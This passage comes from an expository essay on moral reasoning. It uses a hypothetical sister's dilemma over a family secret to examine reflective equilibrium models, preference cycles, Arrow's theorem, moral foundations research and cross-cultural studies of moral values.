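4. She stops believing that gossip about the neighbour is wrong, because nothing in her theory implies it.

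Further rounds change nothing, but if the random choice had gone the other way, she would have ended with the privacy rule and stayed silent. Both results have the highest total of any combination, given her starting point. The next table compares her starting point with three others that Beisbart and colleagues tried.

| Ana starts by accepting | She ends with | Verdict for tonight |
|---|---|---|
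| The verdicts about gossip, the illness and the doctor | Privacy rule | stay silent |
| The same three verdicts and the openness rule | Privacy rule | stay silent |
| All five verdicts | Either rule | stay silent or tell |
| All five, except that she thinks the friend should not tell | Privacy rule | stay silent |

The method works well in the second row. Ana starts with a contradiction, since the openness rule would require her to tell, and she gives up the rule because her other views fit together without it. The third row is more troubling because her five verdicts are consistent with each other but rule out both principles. A thoughtful person might conclude that both rules are too simple and look for a narrower one, such as that people may keep their private affairs to themselves unless somebody is about to make a lasting commitment without knowing about them. That rule would separate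 the fiancée from the brother's partner. The model can't find it because the model's list of principles is fixed and doesn't include it. Reflective equilibrium seems to need specification as a source of new principles.

Ana also loses her view about gossip merely because her favourite theory doesn't cover it, which is strange. A larger coefficient for faithfulness would make her keep more of her original views. Critics have complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, and Beisbart and colleagues reply that this depends on the coefficients. They leave open whether the method fixes the coefficients, whether they vary with the topic, or whether each person may choose her own. If Ana may choose, she has to decide how much simplicity matters compared with her existing convictions before she can apply the method to loyalty and honesty. The model also assumes that all her commitments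 are equally firm, but how firmly she holds each side is a large part of the problem in a moral conflict. The researchers say this assumption would be easy to change.

The process usually works well by its own standard. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points, and 95% of runs ended with the highest possible total. In 75% of those, the theory implied all of the person's commitments and nothing else. When they varied the coefficients at random instead, the figures were 88% and 65%.

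People can reach high totals with different theories. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, simulated a formal model of the method and found that it increased agreement but did not produce a unique result. Ana's table shows both on a small scale. People who start from the first, second and fourth rows disagree about several things but finish with the same theory, while two people who both start from the third row can finish with opposite ones. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model (2023), from *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, every individual was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, but it was surprisingly hard for a community to converge on a small number of them. The two findings are compatible, since agreement can increase and still be far from complete. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is best understood as a pluralist account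 of justification, on which different people can be justified in holding different views.

Rawls sometimes described the method as a kind of discovery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he thought that a person's principles represent her moral conception and characterise her moral sensibility. That is plausible for someone in the first row, whose three verdicts already follow from one rule, but it can't be right for the third row, where a random choice determines whether Ana tells. For real people, which principle they happen to think of first could have the same effect as that random choice. People also adjust their beliefs to fit an emerging verdict, as in the libel experiment, so Ana can't assume that views which fit together now did so before she began reflecting.

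### Three values with one vote each

Ana might prefer to leave out principles and ask which option most of her values support. Suppose she ranks her three options by each value as follows.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | tell | urge her brother | stay silent |
| Loyalty | urge her brother | stay silent | tell |
| Care | stay silent | tell | urge her brother |

The ranking for care may reflect that silence upsets nobody tonight, telling is painful but ends the partner's waiting, and urging leaves the partner frightened and puts pressure on a sick man.

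Honesty and care favour telling over urging, honesty and loyalty favour urging over silence, and loyalty and care favour silence over telling. Each option therefore loses to another by two votes to one, so Ana keeps moving from one to the next without settling. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem for elections in 1785.

If Ana compares two options, keeps the winner and then compares it with the third, whichever option she considers last will win. If she starts with telling and urging, telling wins but then loses to silence. If she starts with urging and silence, urging wins but then loses to telling. She could follow this procedure honestly and feel that she had settled the matter, when her answer depended only on the order in which the options occurred to her.

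The result also depends on how she counts her values. Ross thought that the duty not to lie came partly from an implicit promise, so it isn't obvious how to separate one value from another. Suppose Ana counts keeping promises as a fourth value, separate from loyalty but with the same ranking. Urging now beats silence by three votes to one and ties with telling, while telling loses to silence. This change to her list alone removes the cycle and puts urging ahead.

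Kenneth May tested whether people have circular preferences of this kind in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954). According to Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, May asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The partners, x, y and z, differed in three ways:

- x was more intelligent than y, who was more intelligent than z.
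- y was better looking than z, who was better looking than x.
- z was richer than x, who was richer than y.

Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z and z over x. May attributed this to their choosing whoever was better in two out of three respects.

Random answers would also produce cycles, about 15 or 16 among 62 students, because three choices between two options can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular. But only about half would run in the direction that May's explanation predicts. The 17 cycles in that direction are about twice as many as chance would produce, so some students probably did choose by majority. The other 45 students had no cycle, perhaps because they cared mainly about one quality or considered how much better one partner was than another.

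In a test published in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose gave 74 students every possible pair from a list of 13 crimes and asked which crime in each pair was more serious. Moscati reports that the students produced 341 cycles, in which they judged one crime worse than a second, the second worse than a third, and the third worse than the first. Only three students produced none. Two months later, the same students produced 336 cycles, but more than 90% of the original ones did not recur. Those that did recur involved crimes that the students had ranked very close together at the start. Rose concluded that nearly all the cycles came from carelessness or from guessing between crimes that seemed equally bad.

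That fits the evidence from the kidney studies, in which people wavered mostly over close calls. But it doesn't fully explain May's result, because guessing should not favour one direction. May had also designed the partners in his study so that the students' criteria would conflict, whereas Rose used ordinary crimes. *Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) suggests that the choice of options makes a big difference. It reports an experiment using sets of simple lotteries over which preferences might be expected to cycle, and finds that cycles could be the most common pattern even after considering random error. Lotteries involve no clash between moral values, but the result makes it harder to dismiss all circular preferences as mistakes. Even if Ana rarely faces a cycle, she could face one tonight.

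### Arrow's theorem inside one person

Perhaps majority voting is just a bad way to combine values. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is much more general. His theorem is about groups, but Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied it to a single divided person in a 1986 essay on Goethe's *Faust*. Adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), his conditions for a method of combining Ana's values would be:

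1. *Unrestricted domain.* The method works whatever rankings her values give.
2. *Ordering.* It ranks her options from better to worse, possibly with ties but never in a circle.
3. *Unanimity.* If every value ranks one option above another, so does the overall ranking.
4. *No dictator.* No single value prevails every time it favours one option over another, whatever the other values favour.
5. *Independence.* The overall ranking of two options depends only on how each value ranks those two.

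When there are at least three options, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority voting fails the second. Ana could satisfy four of the five by ranking her options by honesty alone, but then she would have to tell the partner no matter how trivial the question or how solemn the promise.

Ana might instead reject the first condition, because her values may never produce the troublesome rankings. Her options fall along a line according to how much the partner learns, from silence through urging to telling. The rankings for honesty and loyalty each have a top option on this line, and options rank lower the further they are from it. Economists call such rankings *single-peaked*. The ranking for care breaks the pattern because it puts the middle option last. If it instead put silence first, urging second and telling third, urging would beat both alternatives by two votes to one. Duncan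 Black showed in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when an odd number of voters all have single-peaked rankings along the same line. So Ana should think hard about whether urging her brother is really the least caring option, because the cycle disappears if she decides it isn't.

Susan Hurley rejected the same condition for a different reason. *Plural identities and preference formation* (Binder 2014) summarises her objection as being that Arrow's conditions leave out how value judgments depend on the non-evaluative features of the options. Voters can rank the same candidates however they like, but a lie can't rank above a truthful answer in terms of honesty unless something about the two acts changes. A method for combining values therefore needn't handle every conceivable ranking. This is a good reason to doubt that the full theorem applies to one person, but it doesn't help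 Ana much, because her cycle comes from a single set of rankings that seem possible.

Binder shows that two values are enough to produce a cycle when values leave some options unranked against each other. Suppose one value decides whenever the other gives no ranking. If honesty favours A over B and C over D, while loyalty favours B over C and D over A, the four options form a cycle, even though the two values never directly disagree. Binder also describes a rule that avoids cycles, provided the values are consistent with one another in a certain way. The rule ranks one option above another only if at least one value favours it and none opposes it. Ana's values meet the consistency requirement, but whichever option she might rank above another, at least one value opposes it, so the rule avoids a cycle by ranking none of her options.

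A more promising response is to consider how strongly each value supports each option. The table scores each option out of 10 under each value. The scores are invented, but they match the rankings that produced the cycle.

| | Tell | Urge | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Care, if little is at stake | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **14** | **19** | **13** |
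| Care, if a lot is at stake | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| **Total** | **15** | **16** | **18** |

If Ana can compare strengths across her values, she can add them up and rank her options by the totals, which never produces a cycle. This method violates Arrow's independence condition, which requires the comparison of two options to depend only on how each value ranks them. Every value ranks telling and silence the same way in both versions, but telling has the higher total in one and the lower total in the other. The method would still satisfy a revised condition that requires the comparison to depend only on the two options' scores.

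Arrow excluded strengths because he thought it made no sense to add a quantity in one person's mind to a quantity in another's. Ana's values are all in one mind, so his reason doesn't apply to her directly. But Gregory Kavka (1991) doubted that individual choice is less problematic than collective choice, and his case would be strong if her values had no common scale. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that people have no universal scale of value, and that Arrow's theorem therefore limits individual choice too. In their view, people compare options only by more specific standards that reflect their current goals, motives or state. If so, Ana might favour urging when she thinks about keeping the family together, and telling when she thinks about facing the partner tomorrow.

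She may not need precise numbers. The encyclopedia's entry on Arrow describes a method that uses grades, such as excellent, good, acceptable, poor and terrible, and ranks each option by its middle grade. Suppose Ana's values grade her options like this:

| | Tell | Urge | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | excellent | good | terrible |
| Loyalty | terrible | excellent | acceptable |
| Care | poor | terrible | acceptable |
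| Middle grade | poor | good | acceptable |

Urging wins, although the rankings are the same as before. She still has to judge whether a "poor" rating on care is worse than an "acceptable" one on loyalty, but that is much easier than deciding how many units of care equal one of loyalty.

If Ana's values had definite strengths before she sat down to think, adding or grading only makes explicit an answer she was already committed to. But the evidence on wording and order suggests that her values leave a range of strengths open. If so, she partly creates the answer when she picks a number or grade within that range.

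### Methods built for moral uncertainty

Philosophers who study moral uncertainty have developed two ways of combining rival moral theories that seem as though they might help Ana. The first is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*, as in Theisen's calculation about the abortion, which weighted each view's score by the doctor's confidence in it. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the second, the *moral parliament*, which avoids a single sum. The person imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and does whatever the delegates would agree on after bargaining and voting.

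Expected choiceworthiness doesn't fit Ana's situation as it stands. At most one of the doctor's two views is true, so it makes sense to be 70% sure of one and 30% sure of the other. Ana, however, is certain that honesty, loyalty and care all count, so she accepts one moral view with three parts. Since she has no other view to weigh it against, the method reduces to doing what is best according to that view, and she still doesn't know what that is.

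Calling Ana's weights probabilities would be misleading, even though she could give each value a probability of one third. That would only divide the totals in the table of scores by three, without changing whether urging wins. If the doctor learns that the fetus has no moral status, then that objection to the abortion never had any force. Nothing Ana could learn about honesty would similarly show that her promise had never mattered. She would also have reason to make amends to whichever person she let down, whereas someone who was merely hedging might discover that she had wronged nobody.

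The method is more useful if Ana is certain of her values but unsure of their weights. Suppose she is sure that honesty counts for 4 in favour of telling, but she is 60% confident that loyalty counts for 3 in favour of silence and 40% confident that it counts for 6. Leaving care aside, telling is probably right. But the expected weight of loyalty is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 6 = 4.2, so the method recommends silence, because wrongly telling would be a larger mistake than wrongly staying silent. This is a reasonable way to handle ignorance, and it is easier here than between whole theories, since both possibilities use the same scale. But it makes no sense if her values fix only a range of weights, because then there is no true number for her to be uncertain about.

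The moral parliament seems to allow more compromise, and bargaining between values suits a divided person better than averaging over theories. But Ana has to decide how many delegates each value gets. She can't assign them by confidence, because she is equally certain of all three values. To assign them by weight, she would first need to know the weights. If she gives each value one delegate and lets them vote, the result will be the same cycle as before.

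Bargaining doesn't break the cycle either if the delegates can discuss only Ana's three original options. Suppose that when they fail to agree, one option is picked at random. Each option is some delegate's last choice, and that delegate would rather risk the random pick than accept it. The delegate for care, for instance, would refuse to let Ana put the partner off and press her brother.

Real parliaments get past such deadlocks by trading across issues, and Ana can do something similar by changing the options. The delegate for care might accept urging her brother to explain if Ana also spent the evening with the partner and offered to be there when he did. The delegate for honesty could insist that she say openly that there is something she can't discuss, instead of pretending to know nothing. Counting votes or adding up strengths could not have found this plan, because it was not among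 the original three options. In this case reflection does create the answer, and Tomas, bargaining among the same three values, might well reach a different plan.

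## Whether moral judgment is one system or several

Honesty, loyalty and care may not be separate concerns, though each had its own delegate in Ana's imaginary parliament. She may judge lies, betrayals and injuries in the same way, out of a single moral concern. Or she may judge them in different ways, in which case "moral judgment" is a loose name for several things, and we may learn very little about family secrets from a theory based on trolley cases.

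Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Thalia Wheatley argued in 2012, and again in *Are moral judgments unified?* (2014), that moral judgment is not a single system. In *The Disunity of Morality* (2017), Sinnott-Armstrong compares morality to memory. Psychologists once thought of memory as one thing, but they now distinguish remembering that a bat is a mammal, remembering seeing a bat yesterday and remembering how to ride a bicycle. A patient known as H. M. had brain lesions that severely impaired his memory for events but left his general knowledge and skills largely intact. Research on memory became easier once psychologists made these distinctions, and Sinnott-Armstrong expects the same of research on morality.

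### Six candidates for a common feature

Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley set a demanding standard for unity. Moral judgments are unified only if they share a feature that supports important generalisations about what is distinctive of them, as Sackris and Larsen explain in *Are there “Moral” Judgments?* (2023). The feature must therefore belong to all moral judgments and set them apart from other judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Wheatley's 2014 paper considers six candidates and rejects them all because each has fairly simple counterexamples.

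- *Content* is what the judgments are about. Harm is the obvious suggestion, but people have also condemned masturbation, homosexual relations and eating the wrong food. Sackris and Larsen think it takes "a good deal of mental gymnastics" to find a victim in such cases.
- *Phenomenology* is what it feels like to make the judgment. Anger at an assault feels different from revulsion at incest, and someone may judge that a stranger should repay a loan without feeling anything much.
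- *Force* is the hold a judgment has on the person who makes it. R. M. Hare thought that moral prescriptions override all others. But a Mormon who believes he shouldn't consume hot drinks may occasionally have one anyway, because he doesn't consider the rule very serious.
- *Form* is the logical shape of the judgment, such as applying to everyone in the same situation. "Don't touch a hot stove" applies to everyone too. And a man may feel that he must give up his career to nurse his father without thinking that every son in his position must.
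- *Function* is what the judgments are for, perhaps helping people to live together. Table manners and traffic rules also do this, while someone who condemns his own private fantasies isn't regulating anyone else.
- *Brain mechanisms* are the last candidate. Sackris and Larsen cite several reviews which conclude that moral judgments depend on general processes, such as working out what people intend. Two of the areas involved in judging an act wrong seem to respond to unpleasant things of all kinds.

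These examples make it very unlikely that a single feature defines moral judgment. They are weaker evidence against the idea that moral judgments form a useful category, because many useful categories include atypical members, such as a dog that has lost a leg and never barks.

### A cluster of features

Victor Kumar argues that moral judgment is unified because it is a *homeostatic property cluster*, a kind whose typical features tend to occur together because something keeps them together, though some members lack one or more. The features of moral judgment, he says, are that people think of a moral wrong as serious, as wrong in other places and times, as wrong whatever an authority says, and as objective, meaning roughly that if two people disagree about it, at least one is mistaken.

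The evidence comes mainly from Elliot Turiel's research on how children distinguish moral rules from conventions, which Sackris reviews in *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*. Most children treated hitting as wrong whatever the rules, as in Haidt's example, but said wearing pyjamas to school would be more acceptable if the school allowed it. One five-year-old said a school could even let children go naked on warm days, because then "it is the rule".

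Kumar accepts that these judgments come from more than one mechanism, with conscious deliberation producing moral beliefs and unconscious processes producing moral emotions. He argues that these beliefs and emotions influence each other enough to stay consistent. Someone who decides that eating meat is wrong, for example, may gradually come to find it repellent.

One objection is that people don't always treat morality as objective. In a study by Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley, participants tended to say that someone must be mistaken in a disagreement about robbery, but not in one about abortion. Kumar replies that the participants may only have doubted that anyone could settle the abortion question. He also says that one missing feature isn't enough to refute a theory about clusters of features, and that his critics would have to find clear moral judgments that lack several.

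Sackris and Larsen offer "You shouldn't smoke", which people usually say on medical authority and without treating it as very serious. This is a poor example, since it is as likely to be health advice as a moral judgment. Some religious rules are better examples, because believers may accept them only on authority and think they bind only members of the faith. Sackris and Larsen also object that Galileo's claim that the Earth goes round the Sun had all four features. But Kumar's features are meant to distinguish moral judgments from other judgments about what is good, bad, right or wrong, and Galileo's claim was about none of these. The rule against touching a hot stove is harder to dismiss. Kumar can exclude it by saying that morality concerns how people treat one another, but then the four features are not enough on their own to identify moral judgments.

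Sackris also argues that if no distinctive mental process produces moral judgments, the distinction between morality and convention reveals nothing deep about how people judge. This doesn't seem to follow, because people reliably distinguish gifts from loans and treat them very differently, presumably without a separate mental process for each.

Kumar's view plausibly describes how people classify their judgments. Ana would probably say that lying is seriously wrong, and so is betraying her brother, and she wouldn't change her mind if an official told her otherwise. By Kumar's standard, the two judgments belong to the same kind. But she could reach them through different mental processes, so his view doesn't settle whether moral judgment is one system.

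### Harm, dishonesty and disgust in the scanner

Researchers have looked for separate systems by scanning people's brains as they judge different kinds of wrong. In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Carolyn Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong, Wheatley and their collaborators asked participants to judge stories about physical harm, dishonesty and sexual acts that most people find disgusting, as well as neutral stories. They compared brain activity during the stories that participants judged wrong with activity during the neutral ones.

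Dishonest acts produced activity in areas associated with thinking about other people's minds, disgusting acts in areas associated with emotion, and harmful acts in areas associated with understanding actions. Only one region, in the upper middle part of the frontal lobes, was more active for all three kinds of wrong than for neutral stories. But it also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that participants did not think were wrong, so its activity can't simply be a response to wrongness.

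Frederic Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong and others (2023) tested the categories of Haidt's moral foundations theory in *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*. They scanned the brains of 64 people who judged short descriptions of moral violations and of breaches of convention. Moral violations produced more overall activity than breaches of convention in areas that people use to think about other minds. The researchers also compared fine patterns of activity within regions, since two kinds of story can activate different points in a region but produce the same average activity. Each moral foundation had a distinguishable pattern, spread widely across the cortex, and responses varied with participants' political views.

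The first analysis found something that moral judgments share, and the second found differences between them, but neither result settles whether moral judgment is one system or several. People also think about other minds when they follow a film or play poker, so the shared activity isn't specific to morality.

Different patterns of brain activity don't establish separate systems either, because stories about different kinds of wrong also differ in other ways. A story about a liar makes readers think about what he believes and what he wants others to believe, whether or not they condemn him. Parkinson and her co-authors found that brain activity differed more reliably between harm, dishonesty and disgust than between acts of the same type that people judged wrong and not wrong. This suggests that much of the activity reflected the subject of the story rather than the moral judgment. A scanner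 could probably distinguish someone adding up the price of apples from someone adding up the price of nails, although both are doing the same arithmetic.

The evidence about memory was stronger because H. M. lost one kind of memory and kept others. A comparable patient in moral research would lose the ability to judge betrayals, for example, but still judge injuries and lies normally. In the research on sacrificial dilemmas, the nearest case is the patients with ventromedial damage, but they judged some harms unusually and others as most people do. Their cases therefore don't show that people judge harm separately from other moral concerns.

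### Several foundations or one template

Moral foundations theory, which Haidt developed with Jesse Graham and others, is the best-known theory on which morality has several parts. In its standard form it proposes at least five foundations:

- *care*, or protecting others and preventing suffering
- *fairness*, including justice and returning favours
- *loyalty* to one's group
- *authority*, including respect for superiors and traditions
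- *purity*, both physical and spiritual

The foundations are supposed to be innate, appear early in life and produce intuitions more or less automatically. People differ in how strongly they feel each one. In many studies, liberals give more weight to care and fairness than to the other three, while conservatives weight all five more equally.

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think that one template underlies all moral judgment. In their theory of *dyadic morality*, people judge an act by comparing it with a typical case of harm, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim. The closer the resemblance, the more immoral the act seems. The harm only has to be perceived, so someone who thinks flag-burning endangers the country and someone who thinks it hurts nobody will disagree about whether it is wrong, even though both use the same template.

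Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward (2014) provided some of the best evidence for this in *The Myth of Harmless Wrongs in Moral Cognition*. In five studies, people perceived victims even in wrongs that seem to have none. They did so when they had little time to invent a victim. Such wrongs also brought the idea of harm to mind. If people only added victims later to defend their verdicts, as Haidt's account of moral dumbfounding suggests, they shouldn't have perceived them this quickly.

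This is good evidence that wrongness and harm are closely connected in people's minds, but weaker evidence that perceived harm comes first. A quick feeling that an act is wrong could make people think of victims, just as Julie and Mark's critics may have expected the affair to end badly because it appalled them. There is also a danger of defining "harm" so broadly that it covers anything people object to. If damage to a soul, a tradition or the moral order counts, it is hard to imagine a wrong that couldn't fit the template.

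In *When ignorance is no excuse* (2011), Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe reported one of the strongest experiments supporting the view that moral judgment is several systems. They compared how much a person's intentions matter in judgments of harm and of incest. Participants were more forgiving of someone who had harmed another person by accident than of someone who had committed incest unknowingly. They also judged a failed attempt to harm someone more wrong than a failed attempt to commit incest. Intention therefore mattered more for harm than for incest, as one would expect if people judge the two by different rules.

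Gray and Jonathan Keeney replied in 2015 that researchers' stories about purity tend to be stranger and less serious than their stories about harm. The difference in seriousness can't explain Young and Saxe's whole result, because participants judged the accidental incest more harshly than the accidental harm. Strangeness might explain it, and so might the belief that incest does damage even when the couple don't know they are related. To rule out both explanations, researchers would need to match the stories for strangeness and perceived harm.

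More recent debate has focused on purity and on the number of foundations. In *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* (2023), Gray and his collaborators argue that researchers have used "purity" for too many different things for it to be a single foundation. In the same year, Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and others revised their questionnaire, dividing fairness into equality and proportionality. Some researchers find that two broad factors describe people's answers well enough, while others propose seven kinds of moral value. In a 2025 review, *Morality in Our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics*, Gray and Samuel Pratt still trace all these values to perceived harm.

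A list of five or seven moral foundations can be a good description of what people care about even if the foundations don't each have their own mental system. Questionnaires are particularly poor at showing whether they do, because someone can rate every foundation as important without ever saying which matters more.

### Making people choose between foundations

In *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (Ahluwalia‐McMeddes, Moore and colleagues, 2024), each participant completed 160 trials. Each trial showed two words or phrases from different moral foundations, and the participant had to decide quickly which was better or worse, such as whether it is worse to be cruel or promiscuous. A foundation's score was the share of its appearances in which the participant chose it.

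The first study tested 75 students in Britain. On average they chose care 70% of the time, fairness 57%, loyalty 46%, purity 39% and authority 37%. The researchers then compared the ranking of the foundations from each person's choices with the ranking from their questionnaire. The average rank correlation was 0.50, which means that, ignoring ties, the two rankings put about three in four pairs of foundations in the same order. The paper understates this agreement by calling it a 50% match, because the correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

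The researchers also studied how long people took, using a *drift-diffusion model*. In this model, a person gathers evidence for one option or the other until the balance reaches a threshold. Suppose Ana needs 3 units of evidence to decide. If she values care far more than purity, the balance might move towards care by 2 units a second, and she would decide in 1.5 seconds. If she values two foundations almost equally, the balance might move by only 0.5 units a second, and she would need 6 seconds. (These numbers are invented and leave out the random variation that sometimes makes people choose the option they value less.)

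As the model predicts, participants gathered evidence more slowly when they valued the two foundations about equally. They were also somewhat quicker to choose between their two most valued foundations than between their second and third. This suggests that a choice between two very important things isn't necessarily slow, at least when people are choosing between words on a screen.

Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and colleagues interpret this as evidence for several distinct foundations, but a single template would produce the same pattern. If people chose whichever item seemed more harmful, they would usually choose cruelty over promiscuity, decide faster when one item seemed much more harmful than the other, and produce a stable ranking of the five headings. Participants didn't rate how harmful each item seemed, so the study can't distinguish five systems from one system that ranks five kinds of harm.

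Two further studies tested whether these choices were intuitive. One gave some of its 99 participants a distracting task of counting tones, and the other gave some of its 89 participants alcohol. Neither the task nor the alcohol weakened the match with the questionnaire. But the manipulations may have been weak, because many participants counted the tones badly and the researchers didn't measure blood alcohol levels.

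The last study compared how well the two methods predicted political views in 700 British adults. The first two columns of the table give the correlations between foundation scores and conservatism. The last two give the share of the variation in political views that the scores account for, calculated from the published correlations.

| | Questionnaire | Forced choices | Explained by questionnaire alone | Explained by both |
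|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.24 | −0.24 | 6% | 8% |
| Fairness | −0.30 | −0.47 | 9% | 24% |
| Loyalty | 0.36 | 0.22 | 13% | 14% |
| Authority | 0.50 | 0.39 | 25% | 26% |
| Purity | 0.36 | 0.26 | 13% | 15% |

The share of the variance in political views that two scores explain together is (*a*² + *b*² − 2*abc*) ÷ (1 − *c*²), where *a* and *b* are the scores' correlations with political views and *c* is their correlation with each other. In the case of fairness, *c* is 0.35, so the share is (0.090 + 0.221 − 0.099) ÷ 0.878, or about 24%.

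Forced choices therefore added a lot for fairness and very little for the other foundations. But the result for fairness is less impressive than it looks. Choosing fairness always means rejecting something else, so a high score for fairness partly reflects a low opinion of authority or purity. The forced-choice score for fairness was more closely related to the questionnaire's score for authority (−0.52) than to its score for fairness (0.35). Together, the questionnaire's scores for fairness and authority already explain about 33% of the variation in political views, and adding the forced-choice score for fairness raises this only to about 35%.

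The paper is more favourable to the forced-choice scores, reporting that a statistical model linking them to political attitudes fitted far better than a similar model of the questionnaire scores. But the fit statistics it uses are suitable for comparing models of the same data, and these two models were fitted to different scores on different scales. The attitudes explained more of the variation in the questionnaire scores for every foundation except fairness. Forced choices are still a useful addition because they record what people put first when they can't have everything, but they don't clearly predict political views better than the questionnaire does.

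Choosing the worse of two words is also very different from Ana's problem. She may be sure that betrayal is generally worse than evasion and still not know whether it is right to keep this secret from this person. The five foundations don't include honesty as a separate category.

### Two values or two victims

If Ana has several moral systems, it is not surprising that they sometimes conflict, since one might respond to the broken promise and another to the lie. They might also lack a common scale, which would help to explain why a small improvement to one option does not settle her choice.

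If dyadic morality is right, Ana is comparing the harm to her brother if she tells with the harm to his partner if she stays silent. Loyalty and honesty would matter to her because she perceives harm in betrayal and deceit. She could still be badly torn, as Sophie was between her two children. But learning more about how each person would suffer should help her more than asking whether promises generally outweigh truthfulness. Her disagreement with Tomas might also be about who would be hurt, and how much.

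The number of systems doesn't determine how she decides. Several systems could contribute to one overall judgment, as in the brain imaging research on feelings and outcomes. A single template for harm doesn't specify how much of the partner's fear would justify a given amount of humiliation for the brother.

Some versions of Ana's case would distinguish the two theories better than the existing experiments do. Suppose her brother has died, and the partner now asks what he was hiding. Telling can no longer hurt him. If Ana still feels bound by her promise, loyalty seems to matter apart from harm. A defender of dyadic morality could answer that she perceives harm to his memory. Researchers would therefore have to ask people how much harm they perceive to everyone involved, including the dead, before asking for a verdict. They could then compare people who perceive equal harm in telling but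 were given different versions of the case, one in which Ana had promised to keep the secret and one in which she had not. If the promise still changed their verdicts, perceived harm could not fully explain them.

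## What societies share in morality and where they differ

Ana's values, and her trouble in ranking them, may depend a good deal on where she grew up. In another country, a sister in her position might feel no conflict, because everyone she knows puts promises within the family first. Researchers have compared societies at each of the three levels of detail. They have studied values mostly by reading anthropologists' accounts, weights by using questionnaires, and verdicts by asking people in many countries to judge the same cases.

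### Seven values in sixty societies

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse test the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use "cooperation" for any interaction from which everyone involved can gain. Two rivals cooperate in this sense if they display their strength and the weaker one backs down, since both avoid a harmful fight. They derive seven kinds of cooperative behaviour from game theory and biology, and predict that no society considers any of them morally bad.

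They tested this on ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living in a society. They searched ethnographies of 60 societies, drawn from every inhabited region, for passages about ethics and found 3,460 paragraphs. Of these, 761 indicated whether people thought one or more of the seven behaviours were good or bad, which gave 962 observations.

| Behaviour | Societies where it appeared as good | Observations |
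|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 47 of 60 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 | 151 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 |
| Respecting property | 54 | 219 |

In 961 of the 962 observations, people thought the behaviour good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. However, seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk described respect for property as good.

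Failure to find a value in the records of a society is weak evidence that the society lacks it. Curry and his co-authors found more of the seven values in societies with more material in the archive. They also defined fairness narrowly, as dividing something that people would otherwise fight over, so they did not count the ample praise for sharing in general.

The evidence against exceptions is much better for some values than for others. If a quarter of all societies disapproved of dividing disputed resources, a random sample of nine would still include none of them about 8% of the time (0.75⁹). A random sample of 54 would probably include much rarer exceptions. If only one society in twenty disapproved of respecting property, the chance of finding none would be about 6% (0.95⁵⁴).

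The study also required little evidence of approval. It counted the mere phrase "family loyalty" or "property rights" as evidence that people considered the behaviour good, although the phrase might be the anthropologist's own. And the theory allows exceptions when one kind of cooperation gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other to rob a bank. Curry and his co-authors explain the Chuuk theft in roughly this way, as a display of dominance that overrode respect for property. Without a separate measure of which kind of cooperation is larger, almost any counterexample could be explained in the same way.

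The list is probably incomplete too. Paul Bloom, a psychologist who commented on the study, pointed out that people everywhere seem to care how others treat the dead, and that anyone who punches a stranger unprovoked will be blamed for it. The theory includes no separate value of not harming people. Its defenders reply that whether people condemn harm depends on the context, since they accept it as punishment or self-defence. Honesty is also missing, and Curry and his co-authors leave open whether their theory can explain it. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether existing theories cover the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. It starts instead from traditional lists of acts believed to bring divine punishment, which avoids deciding in advance what to look for.

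Alfano, Cheong and Curry (*Moral universals*, 2024) extended the search to 256 societies by using a computer to count words. They listed words for each of the seven values and the corresponding vices, leaving out ambiguous ones such as "own", which can refer to property but also appears in "her own family". They again found most of the values in most societies and in every region, with minor differences by region and by how societies obtain food.

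This helps confirm that anthropologists write about these subjects nearly everywhere, but word counts are a poor test of whether people approve. The word "steal" can appear as easily in a description of people admiring thieves as in one of people condemning them. Word counts are also a poor measure of how much a moral rule matters to people, because an anthropologist may write a lot about theft where people prize their property or where theft is common.

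Neither study, then, can show how societies rank the values. The hand-coded survey recorded only whether a value was present, and Curry and his co-authors say they could not measure how strongly people held it or how they resolved conflicts between values. Their impression was that the rankings varied. Family seemed to come before group in some societies and after it in others. The duty of revenge seemed overwhelming in some societies, while in others the wish to keep the group together overrode it. They also found 18 passages in which two of the values conflicted, and nine of these conflicts were between family and group.

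Such conflicts can divide people within a single tradition. The philosopher David Wong, another commentator, gives the example of Confucius, who said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep. The later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both men valued family and justice, so a survey that recorded only which values they held would have found no difference between them.

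### A circle of values

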